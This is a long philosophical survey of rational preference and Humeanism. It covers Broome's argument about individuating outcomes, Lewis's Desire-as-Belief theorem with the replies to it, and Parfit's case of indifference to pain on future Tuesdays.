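Broome calls the rule in step 3 a requirement of indifference. He does not decide whether Maurice is rational. If cowardice is a good reason to prefer one way of staying home to another, both rules permit Maurice's preferences. If it isn't, the rule in step 2 treats both ways of staying home as one outcome, and his preferences among the three outcomes form a cycle. The requirement of indifference allows four outcomes, but Maurice must value both ways of staying home equally, and no transitive ranking that does this fits his three choices. Priya's case is easier to judge, because having turned down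 tea doesn't seem to be any reason to value a cup of coffee more.

Under Broome's rules, the woman's preference for ruin over a scratch on her finger is not irrational. Ruin and a scratch differ in ways that make it rational to prefer one to the other, and the rules don't specify which. They forbid only preferences based on differences that don't matter, such as preferring one of two equal pains merely because it comes on a different day of the week. That is enough to refute Humeanism, but showing that the preference in Hume's own example is irrational would take a stronger principle.

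### Preferences that no choice could show

Maurice ranks staying home instead of going to Rome above staying home instead of mountaineering, but he could never choose between the two. The first is available only when the alternative is Rome, and the second only when the alternative is mountaineering. Broome calls preferences like this one non-practical, as opposed to practical preferences, which could show up in a choice.

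A moderate Humean can still require all of a person's preferences, including the non-practical ones, to be transitive. But someone can meet that requirement with any pattern of practical preferences, as long as her non-practical preferences fit them. Broome therefore concludes only that a moderate Humean must permit every pattern of practical preferences.

How bad that is for the theorist depends on who decides what Maurice's non-practical preferences are. Buchak points out that if the theorist may fill them in, Maurice can never violate the axioms. The theorist would also learn little about him, since different ways of filling them in would give him different credences and utilities. She also couldn't tell whether he was trying to maximize expected utility and making mistakes or was aiming at something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another response, which it associates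 with Francesco Guala. On this view, expected utility theory is a way of organizing what we know about a person's beliefs and desires, and it doesn't matter that nobody could violate it.

If Maurice's non-practical preferences are instead facts about him, we can try to find out what they are. Suppose he has already decided to stay home. He may be relieved to hear that the only trip on offer is to Rome, because then nobody can call him a coward. In Jeffrey's theory, which measures how welcome a piece of news would be, this is an ordinary preference.

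### Asking people what they care about

In *Rational preference*, James Dreier (1996) uses such facts to defend moderate Humeanism. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying home because he cares about how it relates to that particular alternative. If so, Dreier counts his preferences as rational. If Maurice never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, they are irrational. As Buchak states Dreier's rule, two outcomes differ if and only if the person actually has a preference between them.

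This rule lets a Humean treat Maurice and Priya differently. If Priya cares only about how drinks taste, getting coffee instead of tea is the same outcome for her as getting coffee instead of milk, and her cycle is irrational. Someone else could make the same choices rationally if she cared which drink she had turned down. Broome is therefore right that no pattern of practical preferences is irrational for everyone. But a moderate Humean can accept that and still call Priya irrational, without judging any of her preferences on its own.

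*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* offers two counterexamples to Dreier's test, which it takes to be whether Maurice, given the choice, would prefer home instead of Rome to mountaineering. In one, Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because going to Italy when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Her choices seem reasonable, yet we have no reason to think she prefers home instead of Rome to mountaineering, so a person can be rational without passing the test.

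Alanis is like Mauricette, except that, as it happens, she would rather turn down Rome and stay home than go mountaineering, because she would be so relieved not to be homesick in Rome. She passes the test, but according to the paper, that preference does not justify her cycle, which comes from how she feels about visiting Rome when she could have stayed home. Passing the test is therefore not sufficient either.

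The test seems to concern the wrong outcome. Mauricette's opinion of Rome, unlike her opinion of home, depends on the alternative. If we split Rome into two outcomes, one for each alternative, we get a consistent ranking: Rome instead of mountaineering, then mountaineering, then home, then Rome instead of home. Dreier's general rule already allows this split, because Mauricette has a preference between the two ways of visiting Rome. The counterexamples therefore refute only one way of applying the rule.

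However, applying it to every option requires many more comparisons. With three holidays, there are six outcomes if each includes the alternative the person turned down. These form 15 pairs, and she could face a choice in only three of them. With ten holidays, there are 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs, of which only 45 are practical. According to the paper, it is implausible that Maurice must think through so many imaginary choices to justify how he describes the options. Dreier could answer that Maurice's preferences make him rational whether or not he has checked them all, just as a person's beliefs can be consistent even if she hasn't compared every pair.

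Philip Pettit's approach requires fewer comparisons. Pettit (1991) argues in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* that the properties of outcomes motivate people. Suppose John wants to go to the cinema, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him. Going has one property that attracts him and another that puts him off, and a single utility for the outcome does not explain how either property motivates him. Under Pettit's rule, outcomes are different if and only if they differ in properties that the person desires or wants to avoid. Maurice wants to avoid cowardice, and staying home is cowardly only when he could have gone mountaineering.

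Pettit's rule makes Maurice's explanation easier to check. If he dislikes cowardice, he will presumably try to avoid it elsewhere, for instance when a friend needs him to speak up at a meeting. To give a similar explanation, Priya would have to want her coffee to have the property of replacing tea.

A Humean cannot forbid Priya to care about replacing tea. The Humean could adopt a rule about which properties are legitimate reasons for a preference. Dietrich and List's theory leaves room for such a rule, since it distinguishes the properties of an option itself from those that depend on the context of choice. But if the Humean excluded the property of replacing tea because it isn't worth caring about, she would be judging single preferences, as Broome does. It is better for her to say that Priya, as we have described her, doesn't care about that property.

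### Whether the description comes first

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies to Broome that decision theory starts with a description of a choice, which is assumed to include everything that matters to the person. In a textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball, for instance, the assumption is that the person cares about the money and not about whether the colour is pretty. Maurice cannot claim both that three outcomes include everything that matters to him and that he needs four. He is irrational if three are enough, but not if he needs four. The paper argues that moderate Humeanism only concerns preferences within a given description, so it neither permits nor forbids limits on redescription, which belong to a separate theory of how to represent a choice.

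Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about a disease that will kill 600 people shows why the description matters. Most people preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But they preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would die. The two certain options have the same result, and so do the two gambles. To call people's answers inconsistent, we have to assume that they care only about how many live and die, not about whether a policy "saves" some people or "lets" others die.

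Jeffrey's theory doesn't remove the problem, even though it makes the desirability of a proposition independent of how finely we divide it. Suppose Maurice thinks that if he stays home, the alternative is equally likely to have been Rome or mountaineering. The utilities in the table then give staying home a desirability of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, which is between Rome and mountaineering, so there is no cycle. But when he actually chooses, he knows what the alternative is, and we still have to decide whether to include it in the description of what he is choosing.

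The paper is right to separate describing a choice from evaluating it, but this alone does not save moderate Humeanism. The paper admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed at the first stage, when we decide what to include in the description. The result depends on whether there are facts about what Maurice cares about beyond his practical preferences. If utilities only summarize those preferences, nothing could make one description of them correct, and Broome's argument succeeds. If desires are real states of mind, they can determine the correct description, and a moderate Humean can keep transitivity.

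### Whether preferences can have utilities

Ralph Wedgwood agrees that rationality concerns real states of mind, but thinks this makes things worse for the Humean. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, he argues that no utility function can measure preferences as Humeans have to understand them, even in a perfectly rational person. He considers whether preferring one thing to another might be liking it more, choosing it, or judging it better.

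Likings often conflict. Someone may like the idea of reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* because it will be illuminating, and dislike the idea because the book is 600 pages of wordy argument. She isn't irrational, but her likings don't give a single ranking of reading the book and not reading it.

Choices can depend on what else is available. Suppose a graduate thinks neither an army career nor a church career is better than the other, and is willing to choose either. If someone also offers her the army career with an extra $500 in salary, she is no longer willing to choose the original army career, but is still willing to choose the church. A utility function cannot represent both sets of choices, because it gives each option the same utility whatever else is on offer.

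She could redescribe the options, as Maurice did. But Wedgwood points out that the proofs that construct a utility function require the same outcome to appear in many different lotteries, including one that yields it for certain. An outcome that exists in only one choice situation can't meet this requirement. Maurice's redescribed outcomes have this problem too. His three choices support the order of the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0, but we would normally use lotteries to measure the gaps between them. It is hard to see how to offer him a lottery between "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" without changing what he turns down.

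Preferences cannot simply follow judgements about which option is better either. Suppose a woman has credence 0.51 that A is better than B by 1 unit and credence 0.49 that B is better than A by 100 units. She thinks A is probably better, but she should choose B, because it has an expected advantage of 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.49. If preferring B means expecting it to be better on average, her preferences will satisfy the axioms. But then her beliefs about goodness guide her choices, and utility, as a measure of preference, is not needed. Wedgwood concludes that a rational choice maximizes the expected value of a special kind of goodness, which he calls choiceworthiness.

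The Humean's best reply is that Wedgwood has left out the overall strength of a person's desires. Wedgwood argues that a desire that takes everything into account would have to result from reasoning, and would therefore be closer to a choice or a judgement. But a toddler torn between two toys may come to want one of them more without judging which is better. The Humean would still have to explain why such desires should obey the axioms.

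Wedgwood's alternative has its own difficulties. He thinks a person can reasonably prefer 100 units of ordinary goodness for certain to an even chance of 0 or 201, although the gamble has a slightly higher average. Choiceworthiness therefore can't be any kind of goodness we already understand, and he describes it as "tailor-made" for a theory of rational choice. It also varies with the options available, so a career in the church is more choiceworthy than the original army career only when the better-paid army career is on offer.

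### Advice for people who want to be steady

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the axioms are not general requirements of instrumental rationality, which means taking the best means to one's ends. Defenders of the money pump usually judge how well a person does by her preferences among outcomes. Thoma argues that the money pump fails by that standard.

Priya's preferences suggest why. She prefers the milk she started with to milk minus three cents. But she prefers tea minus one cent to that milk, coffee minus two cents to tea minus one cent, and milk minus three cents to coffee minus two cents. Whatever she ends up with, she would have preferred something else on the list, so her preferences give no special reason to call the final outcome a mistake.

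Thoma thinks the argument is persuasive because we tacitly judge Priya by a different standard, her more basic desires for features of outcomes, such as having money. By that standard, she has clearly done badly, because she has the same drink and less money. But her basic desires don't require her to follow her preferences at every step. She could refuse one swap, or change her preferences for a moment, and keep her cyclic preferences the rest of the time. Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality requires transitivity only of people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations.

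The same goes for Independence. Suppose Tom has Allais's preferences and holds an option that pays $2,400 on 34 of 100 tickets. He pays $1 to exchange it for one that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets. Someone then draws a ticket and tells him only whether it is one of the 66 that pay nothing under either option. If it isn't, he has a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, and because he likes certainty, he pays another dollar to exchange that chance for a sure $2,400. Whichever ticket is drawn, he gets what his original option would have paid, minus at least a dollar. But he could have avoided this sure loss by turning down the last exchange, although he preferred to make it at the time. Thoma argues that here, too, instrumental rationality requires people to satisfy the axiom only if they desire stability.

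Maurice chooses well by the standard of his basic desires, because each choice spares him something he dislikes, whether boredom, fear or shame. This is true however many outcomes we say he has. If Thoma is right, a moderate Humean can't derive transitivity from the rule about means and ends that Broome described. She has to defend transitivity as a requirement of consistency in its own right, and that requirement applies to Priya only if there is a fact about which differences between outcomes matter to her.

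## Lewis's theorem on desiring things as much as one believes them good

A consistency requirement may rule out Priya's cycle, but it doesn't require her desires to match anything outside themselves. Credences should match the truth, and the obvious counterpart for desires is goodness. Since a person may not know what is good, we can ask at most that her desires follow her beliefs about it. One exact version of this idea is that a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it would be good. David Lewis called this the Desire-as-Belief thesis and argued that nobody could satisfy it while changing her credences by conditionalization.

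Lewis defends a Humean theory of motivation, on which only desires move people to act. In *Desire as Belief*, a 1988 paper that shares its title with Gregory's later book, he imagines a department choosing between two candidates for a job. Neiss is an affable old friend of yours and Meane is the opposite, but Meane is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that would be good. An anti-Humean says that your belief moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, and that a desire can move people without warmth or enthusiasm.

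The anti-Humean could accept this and add that anyone who believes something is good must have such a desire. The Desire-as-Belief thesis expresses that claim as an equation.

### The thesis and Jeffrey's formula

Lewis worked with Jeffrey's theory, in which beliefs and desires have the same objects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, these are propositions, which we can think of as sets of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. A person can ask both how likely it is to rain at the weekend and how welcome the rain would be. If we write V for desirability and P for credence, the thesis is

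V(A) = P(A is good).

Suppose Helen's town may get a bypass, and her credence that it would be good is 0.5. The thesis implies that she should desire it to degree 0.5. Since credences run from 0 to 1, desirabilities must too, with 0 for what she is certain is not good and 1 for what she is certain is good.

In Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of A is the average value of the worlds in which A is true, weighted by the agent's credence in each world given A. To evaluate the bypass, Helen therefore has to consider what is likely to happen if the council builds it, no matter how unlikely she thinks it is to be built.

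### Lewis's refutation

Suppose Helen learns that the council will build the bypass. Her credences conditional on its being built stay the same, because they already assumed that it would be. If she also values each possible world as before, Jeffrey's formula gives the bypass the same desirability as before. Lewis therefore assumed that learning A never changes V(A), which philosophers call Invariance.

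Lewis gave the simplest form of his argument in *Desire as belief II* (1996). Williams sets it out in steps like these in *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010).

1. By the thesis, V(A) = P(A is good).
2. If a person learns A and conditionalizes, her new credence that A is good is P(A is good | A). By the thesis, this is also her new V(A).
3. By Invariance, her new V(A) equals her old one.
4. Therefore P(A is good) = P(A is good | A).

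Step 4 means that A and "A is good" are probabilistically independent. If Helen learns that the council will build the bypass, she must remain exactly as confident as before that the bypass would be good.

She might start out that way. Suppose she divides her credence equally among four possibilities.

| | The bypass would be good | The bypass would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| The council will build it | 1/4 | 1/4 |
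| The council will not build it | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Helen's credence that the bypass would be good is 1/2, both unconditionally and given that the council will build it. Then a friend who knows the council's decision and is never wrong about roads tells her that if the council has rejected the bypass, it has made a mistake. Helen learns only that the council will build the bypass, or that it would be good, or both. This excludes the bottom right cell, so conditionalization gives each of the other three a credence of 1/3. Her credence that the bypass would be good rises to 2/3, but her credence that it would be good given that the council will build it is still 1/2, because the two cells in the top row are still equally likely.

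The thesis implies that Helen should now desire the bypass to degree 2/3. If she then learns that the council will build it, her credence that it would be good falls to 1/2, so her desire should also fall to 1/2. But Invariance implies that learning the bypass will be built should not change how much she desires it. Lewis thought conditionalization too secure to give up, so he rejected the thesis.

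The argument fails only in trivial cases, such as when someone is already certain whether the bypass would be good. Hájek and Pettit note in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that loosening the equation to near-equality or mere proportionality does not help, because the two credences can differ greatly. If Helen had started with credence 0.01 that the council would build the bypass and, independently, credence 0.01 that it would be good, her friend's remark would have raised the second credence to about 0.50. But her credence that it would be good given that the council will build it would have stayed at 0.01.

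### Things that are evidence of their own goodness

Independence is hard to believe even before anyone learns anything. Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, describes John, who comes to parties only when he is in a good mood, in which case the party is a success. Suppose the host has credence 0.5 that John is in a good mood, and his company would be good only if he is. Her credence that it would be good for John to come is then 0.5, but given that he comes it is 1. If a successful party has value 1, John's coming has a desirability of 1 by Jeffrey's formula, which uses the credences given that he comes, but 0.5 by the thesis.

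Lewis's 1988 proof has the similarly odd consequence that no evidence could change both a person's credence in A and her desire for A. Lewis's counterexample comes from *The Pirates of Penzance*. Frederic discovers that Stanley, who escaped the pirates by claiming to be an orphan, is not one. He now thinks the pirates are more likely to be angry with Stanley, and he now wants them to be, because he thinks Stanley deserves it.

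Huw Price suggested changing the thesis to V(A) = P(A is good | A), which gives the right answer about John. According to *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017), Lewis replied that Price's version amounts to a thesis he called Desire by Necessity, V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. If this is true, any two rational people with the same credences must want the same things. Lewis did not try to refute this thesis, which is the most ambitious way of tying desire to goodness. He said only that it was not the right form of anti-Humeanism, apparently because he wanted to argue against a version that left rational people more room to differ.

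### Degrees of goodness

The Desire-as-Belief thesis has another fault, unrelated to learning. It treats things as either good or not good and lets only the person's confidence vary. As Piller observes, being certain that a phone works half the time is different from being half certain that it works perfectly.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, use an example to show how serious the problem is. In their example, your friends Ann and Bob have fallen off a boat and will drown unless someone intervenes. You care about them equally and are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so the thesis implies that the desirability of saving her is close to 1. Saving both would be about twice as desirable, so your credence that saving both would be good would have to be close to 2, which is impossible because no credence can be higher than 1.

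A defender of the thesis could say that you should be less confident that saving Ann would be good. But then your credence could be at most 1/2 with two friends in the water, and at most 1/6 with six, as if you doubted that saving a drowning friend was good. The defender could instead deny that saving both friends is so much better than saving Ann alone. But if your credences were 0.9 for saving Ann and 0.95 for saving both, saving Bob as well would add only 0.05 to the desirability, and most people who had just pulled Ann out would try much harder to save Bob than such a small difference would justify.

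Bradley and Stefánsson argue that "twice as desirable" is meaningful in this example, even though the zero of a utility scale is usually arbitrary, because the thesis itself fixes the scale by assigning 0 to what is certainly bad. If it is certainly bad for both to drown, then saying that saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann means that you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither.

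Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a better equation. On his view, a rational person desires a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness. If g₁, …, gₙ are the degrees of goodness a world could have, then

V(A) = g₁ · P(the world is good to degree g₁ | A) + … + gₙ · P(the world is good to degree gₙ | A).

Suppose Helen thinks that if the council builds the bypass, the world is equally likely to be good to degree 8, because the streets will be safer, or to degree 2, because the road will destroy a wood. She should then desire the bypass to degree 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. Her friend's remark does not change this figure, because it does not change her credences conditional on the council building the bypass. Saving Ann and Bob can be twice as desirable as saving Ann, because degrees of goodness, unlike credences, can exceed 1.

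Bradley and Stefánsson point out that if the desirability of each world is its degree of goodness, Broome's thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula. That is why Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine whether one world is better than another, and anti-Humeans disagree.

On the anti-Humean reading, Broome's thesis requires intrinsic desires to match beliefs about goodness. The woman who prefers ruin to a scratch on her finger violates it if she believes that a world in which she is ruined is worse. But she can satisfy it by believing that such a world is better, and then an anti-Humean has to criticize that belief in order to criticize her.

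### The triviality results

Broome's thesis uses beliefs about the goodness of complete worlds, but people mostly have opinions about the goodness of particular things, such as giving some money to charity. Broome warns against connecting the two by treating the credence that the bypass is good to degree 8 as the credence that the world is good to degree 8 given that the council builds it. His reason is a theorem that Lewis published in 1976. Lewis was attacking the idea that the probability of a conditional is always a conditional probability, so that the probability of "if it rains, the match will be cancelled" is the probability of cancellation given rain. He showed that this could hold only in trivial cases, and philosophers have since called theorems of this kind triviality results.

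The update that caused trouble for Helen also shows why there is no ordinary proposition C in which a person's credence always equals her credence in G given A. Suppose the two credences were equal and she then learned "A or C". Her credence in G given A would not change, because "A or C" is true in every world where A is true. But unless she had already been certain of "A or C" or certain that C was false, her credence in C would rise, and the two credences would no longer be equal.

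Campbell tries to use this kind of equation to defend the Desire-as-Belief thesis. He argues that anyone who accepts the thesis must take the credence that A is good to be really a conditional credence, the credence that something good happens given A. That conditional credence would already assume A, so learning A could not change it, and independence would hold automatically. Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question by treating A and "A is good" as two separate propositions. He admits that Lewis could respond with the 1976 theorem, but says that this would be a different argument and that the theorem is controversial. Campbell's defence has a serious drawback, because if "A is good" cannot be a proposition that a person learns or rules out like any other, it is no longer clear that the thesis ties desires to beliefs.

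Broome's own thesis, without the added equation, is also subject to a triviality result. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen 2015), which treats Broome's thesis and Lewis's Desire by Necessity as the same, proved that the thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. This does not refute the thesis by itself, since a defender may reject one of the other conditions. But Broome's followers cannot add whatever plausible principles they like about rational desire.

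### Goodness that depends on who is judging

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but think it leaves a loophole. Lewis paired each proposition A with a single proposition, "A is good", which stays the same no matter who is thinking about it or what she comes to believe. They propose that "A is good" may express different propositions depending on the person's state of mind, much as the meaning of "I am hungry" depends on who says it. After the friend's remark, Helen's credence in what she used to mean by "the bypass is good" is 2/3, but if she now means something else by it, her credence in that new proposition may still be 1/2.

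Lewis had anticipated this move and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new proposition for each state of mind, we can nearly always find one whose credence matches the desire. Suppose Helen desires the bypass to degree 0.5 and has credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads. Nobody would conclude that heads would make the bypass good. Hájek and Pettit answer that "an easy victory is still a victory", and that the loophole is more than a trick because several established theories of value already make goodness depend on the speaker. For example, according to what G. E. Moore called subjectivism, a person who calls something good is saying that she approves of it.

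A familiar objection to such theories is that if Helen says the bypass is good and her neighbour says it isn't, each is only reporting an attitude, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people may assume their minds work in similar ways, and so take a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has made a mistake. That would explain why they argue, but it still leaves desire with a poor substitute for truth, since a person whose desires match her beliefs about what she approves of may understand herself well without wanting anything worth having.

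Their proposal about what is right, rather than good, does better. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, say that the right act for a person is the one that maximizes expected goodness, calculated from her own credences. Whether it is right for a doctor to prescribe a drug then depends on her beliefs about its effects, but whether her patient's recovery is good does not. Lewis's proof does not apply if a rational doctor's desire to prescribe the drug matches her belief that doing so is right in this sense, because changing her credences also changes which proposition she believes. Goodness would still be the target of her desires, even though it does not depend on what she thinks.

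### Causal decision theory

Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggested in 1997 that Lewis had measured desire in the wrong way. Jeffrey's formula treats an act as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory, a rival account that Lewis favoured for choosing between acts, instead weights each outcome by how likely it would be if the person performed the act.

Suppose a man rarely sees a doctor unless he is ill. His credence that he is ill is 0.1, but it is 0.6 given that he visits the doctor. A visit has utility 4 if he is ill and 9 if he is well. Jeffrey's formula gives the visit a value of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6. But the visit would not make him ill, so causal decision theory gives it a value of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5. If he learns that he is going to visit the doctor, his credence that he is ill rises to 0.6, and the causal value drops to 6, while Jeffrey's value stays at 6. Invariance therefore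 fails for the causal measure, so step 3 of Lewis's argument fails too.

Lewis would not have been persuaded, since he thought that causal decision theory measures which acts are worth choosing and Jeffrey's formula measures how desirable things are. Williams reports that Byrne and Hájek find this separation odd, because it allows a person to rationally prevent something she wants to happen, all things considered, even when it is entirely in her power.

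Williams argues that the escape fails even if desires follow causal decision theory. Some people are certain what would cause what and uncertain only about other things. For them, one standard version of the theory uses the same weights as Jeffrey's, so Lewis's argument applies unchanged. Williams also revives the argument for a version that uses objective chances.

He finds one version in which the thesis is consistent. Its weights come from statements about what would happen if a person acted, but he thinks it gives terrible advice. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets to play a game in which he tosses a fair coin a great many times and sends you to hell if it lands heads every time. If you refuse, you get one sweet. On some theories of such statements, it is true that if you played, the coin would not land heads every time. This version of causal decision theory then gives no weight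 to the risk of hell and recommends playing for the extra sweet.

Even a consistent causal version would not rescue the original thesis, because the case of Ann and Bob counts against that version too. Saving both has about twice the causal value of saving one, but credences still cannot exceed 1.

### Whether learning something should change how much one wants it

Bradley and Stefánsson argue directly against Invariance, as Stefánsson (2014) had done alone a year earlier in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*. In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition that is bound to be true, such as that it will either rain or not, has a fixed desirability. By convention this is 0, because hearing something everyone already knew is no news. For any proposition B, the credence-weighted average of the desirabilities of B and not-B must therefore be 0.

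As a person becomes more confident of B, not-B gets less weight, so V(B) must shrink towards 0. Suppose B is the proposition that she will survive the day, and surviving is always 100 units better for her than dying.

| Credence that she will survive | Desirability of surviving | Desirability of dying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | −50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −90 |
| 0.99 | 1 | −99 |

Once she is certain that she will survive, the desirability of surviving is 0, however much she values her life. Jeffrey accepted this and wrote that someone who believes a proposition "cannot desire that it be true". Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they lack. It also fits economists' habit of measuring desire by what someone would give up for something, since nobody would pay for what she knows she already has.

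Yet Williams derives Invariance from Jeffrey's formula, and both derivations are correct. Williams holds the value of each world fixed. If surviving is always worth 100 and dying 0, the value of a proposition bound to be true rises from 50 to 99 as the woman becomes more confident that she will survive. Bradley and Stefánsson hold the value of that proposition fixed, so the values of the worlds have to change. The gap between surviving and dying is 100 on either scale, and at any given time the two scales rank everything in the same order.

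Lewis had a separate reason for holding the values of worlds fixed. He argued that a complete world includes the truth about what is good in it, so a change in a person's opinions about goodness cannot affect how good she thinks that world would be. For example, he said he would have to value highly a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to be in agony forever, although he was confident that pain is not good and that the world is not actual. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument requires worlds that include facts about their own goodness, and that an anti-Humean who believes that rain tomorrow would be good need not accept that there are such worlds.

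In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) avoid these self-describing worlds by dividing each world into two parts, one containing the ordinary facts and the other the facts about value. If a person's credence in each world is the product of her credences in its two parts, learning ordinary facts never changes her opinions about value, and the thesis and Invariance are both true of her attitudes to ordinary facts. Helen's four cells fit this pattern at first. Her friend's remark breaks the pattern because it concerns both what the council will do and whether the bypass would be good.

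Bradley and List could say that a person never learns anything of this mixed kind, and Williams also thinks this is the natural place to resist Lewis. But people make such remarks all the time, and John's host has mixed opinions before anyone tells her anything. Bradley and List therefore add that Invariance loses its appeal when facts and values are correlated. If news that John is coming makes the host more confident that his coming is good, it should not be surprising that she wants him to come more than she did before.

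Giving up Invariance makes the thesis consistent, but it changes what "good" means. If everything a person knows has the same desirability, then by the thesis she must be equally confident that each thing she knows is good. Once Helen has learned that the council is building the bypass and that the hospital has burned down, she must be as confident that the fire was good as that the bypass is. Bradley and Stefánsson accept the counterpart of this result for degrees of goodness. They explain that the content of propositions about how good things are changes as a person learns, so that a known truth always ends up at the neutral point, but that the underlying order of worlds from worse to better need not change. This view is coherent, but "good" then means something like "better than expected", and most people who think that a fire was bad still think so after taking in the news.

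### Why Humeans might want a link too

Lewis's argument defeats his original equation if goodness comes in only two grades, "good" has a fixed meaning, desirability is measured by holding the values of worlds fixed, and people can learn remarks like the one Helen's friend made. The case of Ann and Bob defeats the two-grade equation without the other assumptions. Neither argument shows that desires have no standard to meet. Someone could still hold that a woman who prefers ruin to a scratch has a mistaken desire simply because ruin is worse, regardless of what she believes about it or how her desires ought to respond to evidence.

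Lewis's proof doesn't depend on what "good" means. We could replace "A is good" throughout with "A would satisfy my considered desires", and the same contradiction would follow. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that many people who think values depend on desires would like to accept that version of the thesis. They may want to say, for instance, that a lawyer is irrational if she keeps craving a partnership she is sure would leave her unsatisfied. If the theorem showed that no standard of goodness applies to desires, it would also show that this standard doesn't apply to hers.

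Piller makes a similar complaint. A Humean might work out which option has the greatest expected utility for her and want it because she believes it is best in that sense. Her desire, too, follows from a belief about what is best. Piller thinks that a proof that rationality could never require this would refute every plausible theory of practical reason, including Lewis's own. His remedy, like Broome's, is to treat degrees of goodness as averages over what might happen. When new evidence changes the average, it also changes which degree of goodness the person's belief is about.

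A requirement of this kind doesn't conflict with the Humean theory of motivation either. Bradley and Stefánsson quote Michael Smith, who wrote that Humeans can allow that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together. The Humean theory implies that you could not have voted for Meane without some desire to do so, but it leaves open whether lacking that desire would have been irrational.

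Whether such a link rules out the preference of the woman with the finger depends on how a Humean measures goodness. If an outcome is good for her to the extent that she now wants it, she satisfies Broome's thesis automatically, and her preference for ruin is beyond criticism. But if its goodness is measured by how well it would satisfy the desires she would have after careful thought, she violates the thesis when she believes that such thought would lead her to prefer keeping her house.

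## Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

Helen can reasonably wonder whether a bypass would be good, but hardly anyone needs to ask whether agony is bad. A preference for pointless agony over mild pain therefore looks like the best candidate for a desire that is irrational no matter what else the person believes and wants. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man with such a preference. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those he will have on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday.

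He makes no mistake about the facts. He knows that the operation will hurt far more on Tuesday, that he will be the person in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. He has no other belief that might justify his indifference. When Tuesday arrives, he minds any pain as much as anyone would.

His preferences can still satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose he rates pains from 0 to 10, and an outcome's utility for him is minus the total pain it contains on days other than future Tuesdays. An operation that hurts at level 9 on Tuesday has utility 0, and one that hurts at level 2 on Wednesday has utility −2. He would even choose the Tuesday operation over a 1 per cent risk of the Wednesday one, because that risk has an expected utility of −0.02. Since he ranks every lottery by its expected utility, he breaks none of the four axioms. His utilities change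 when Tuesday comes, but the theory allows changes in what someone wants for its own sake.

### Parfit's charge of arbitrariness

Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He exempts the likes and dislikes involved in bodily pleasure and pain. He loves cold showers and other people hate them, but neither attitude is irrational. Preferences between possible pains are easier to criticize. A person might sensibly choose the worse of two pains as a penance, or to toughen himself, but the man in the example has no such purpose. He prefers the agony only because it will come on a Tuesday, and Parfit thinks that is no reason to prefer it.

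Because the case may seem too bizarre to teach us anything, Parfit compares it with cruder versions of attitudes that people really have. Many people care less about a pain the further off it is. Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Many people also care more about their own community than about strangers. Parfit imagines someone who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit argues that each person draws an arbitrary line and makes his concern depend on mere position in time or space.

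Parfit's verdict probably depends mostly on the claim that the day of the week is no reason to care less about a pain, rather than on the sharp line between Tuesdays and other days. Suppose a man's concern for future pain fell gradually from Saturday to Tuesday and then rose gradually again. He would draw no sharp line, but his attitude would be just as hard to defend. Broome's requirement of indifference also relies on judgements about which differences can justify a preference. A Humean can reply that nobody needs a reason for an intrinsic desire, and that indifference to pain on Tuesdays is a bare fact about the man, like Parfit's love of cold showers.

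### Reasons to want to avoid agony

Parfit later gave the Humean a more general answer in *Rationality and Reasons*. According to what he calls desire-based theories, a person has a reason to do something only if it might fulfil one of her present desires or she would be motivated to do it after informed deliberation. According to value-based theories, her reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving. Parfit accepts a value-based theory and thinks the most important of these reasons are reasons for having desires. For example, the way a woman's headache feels gives her a reason both to want it to stop and to take an aspirin. She would have this reason even if she somehow lacked the desire.

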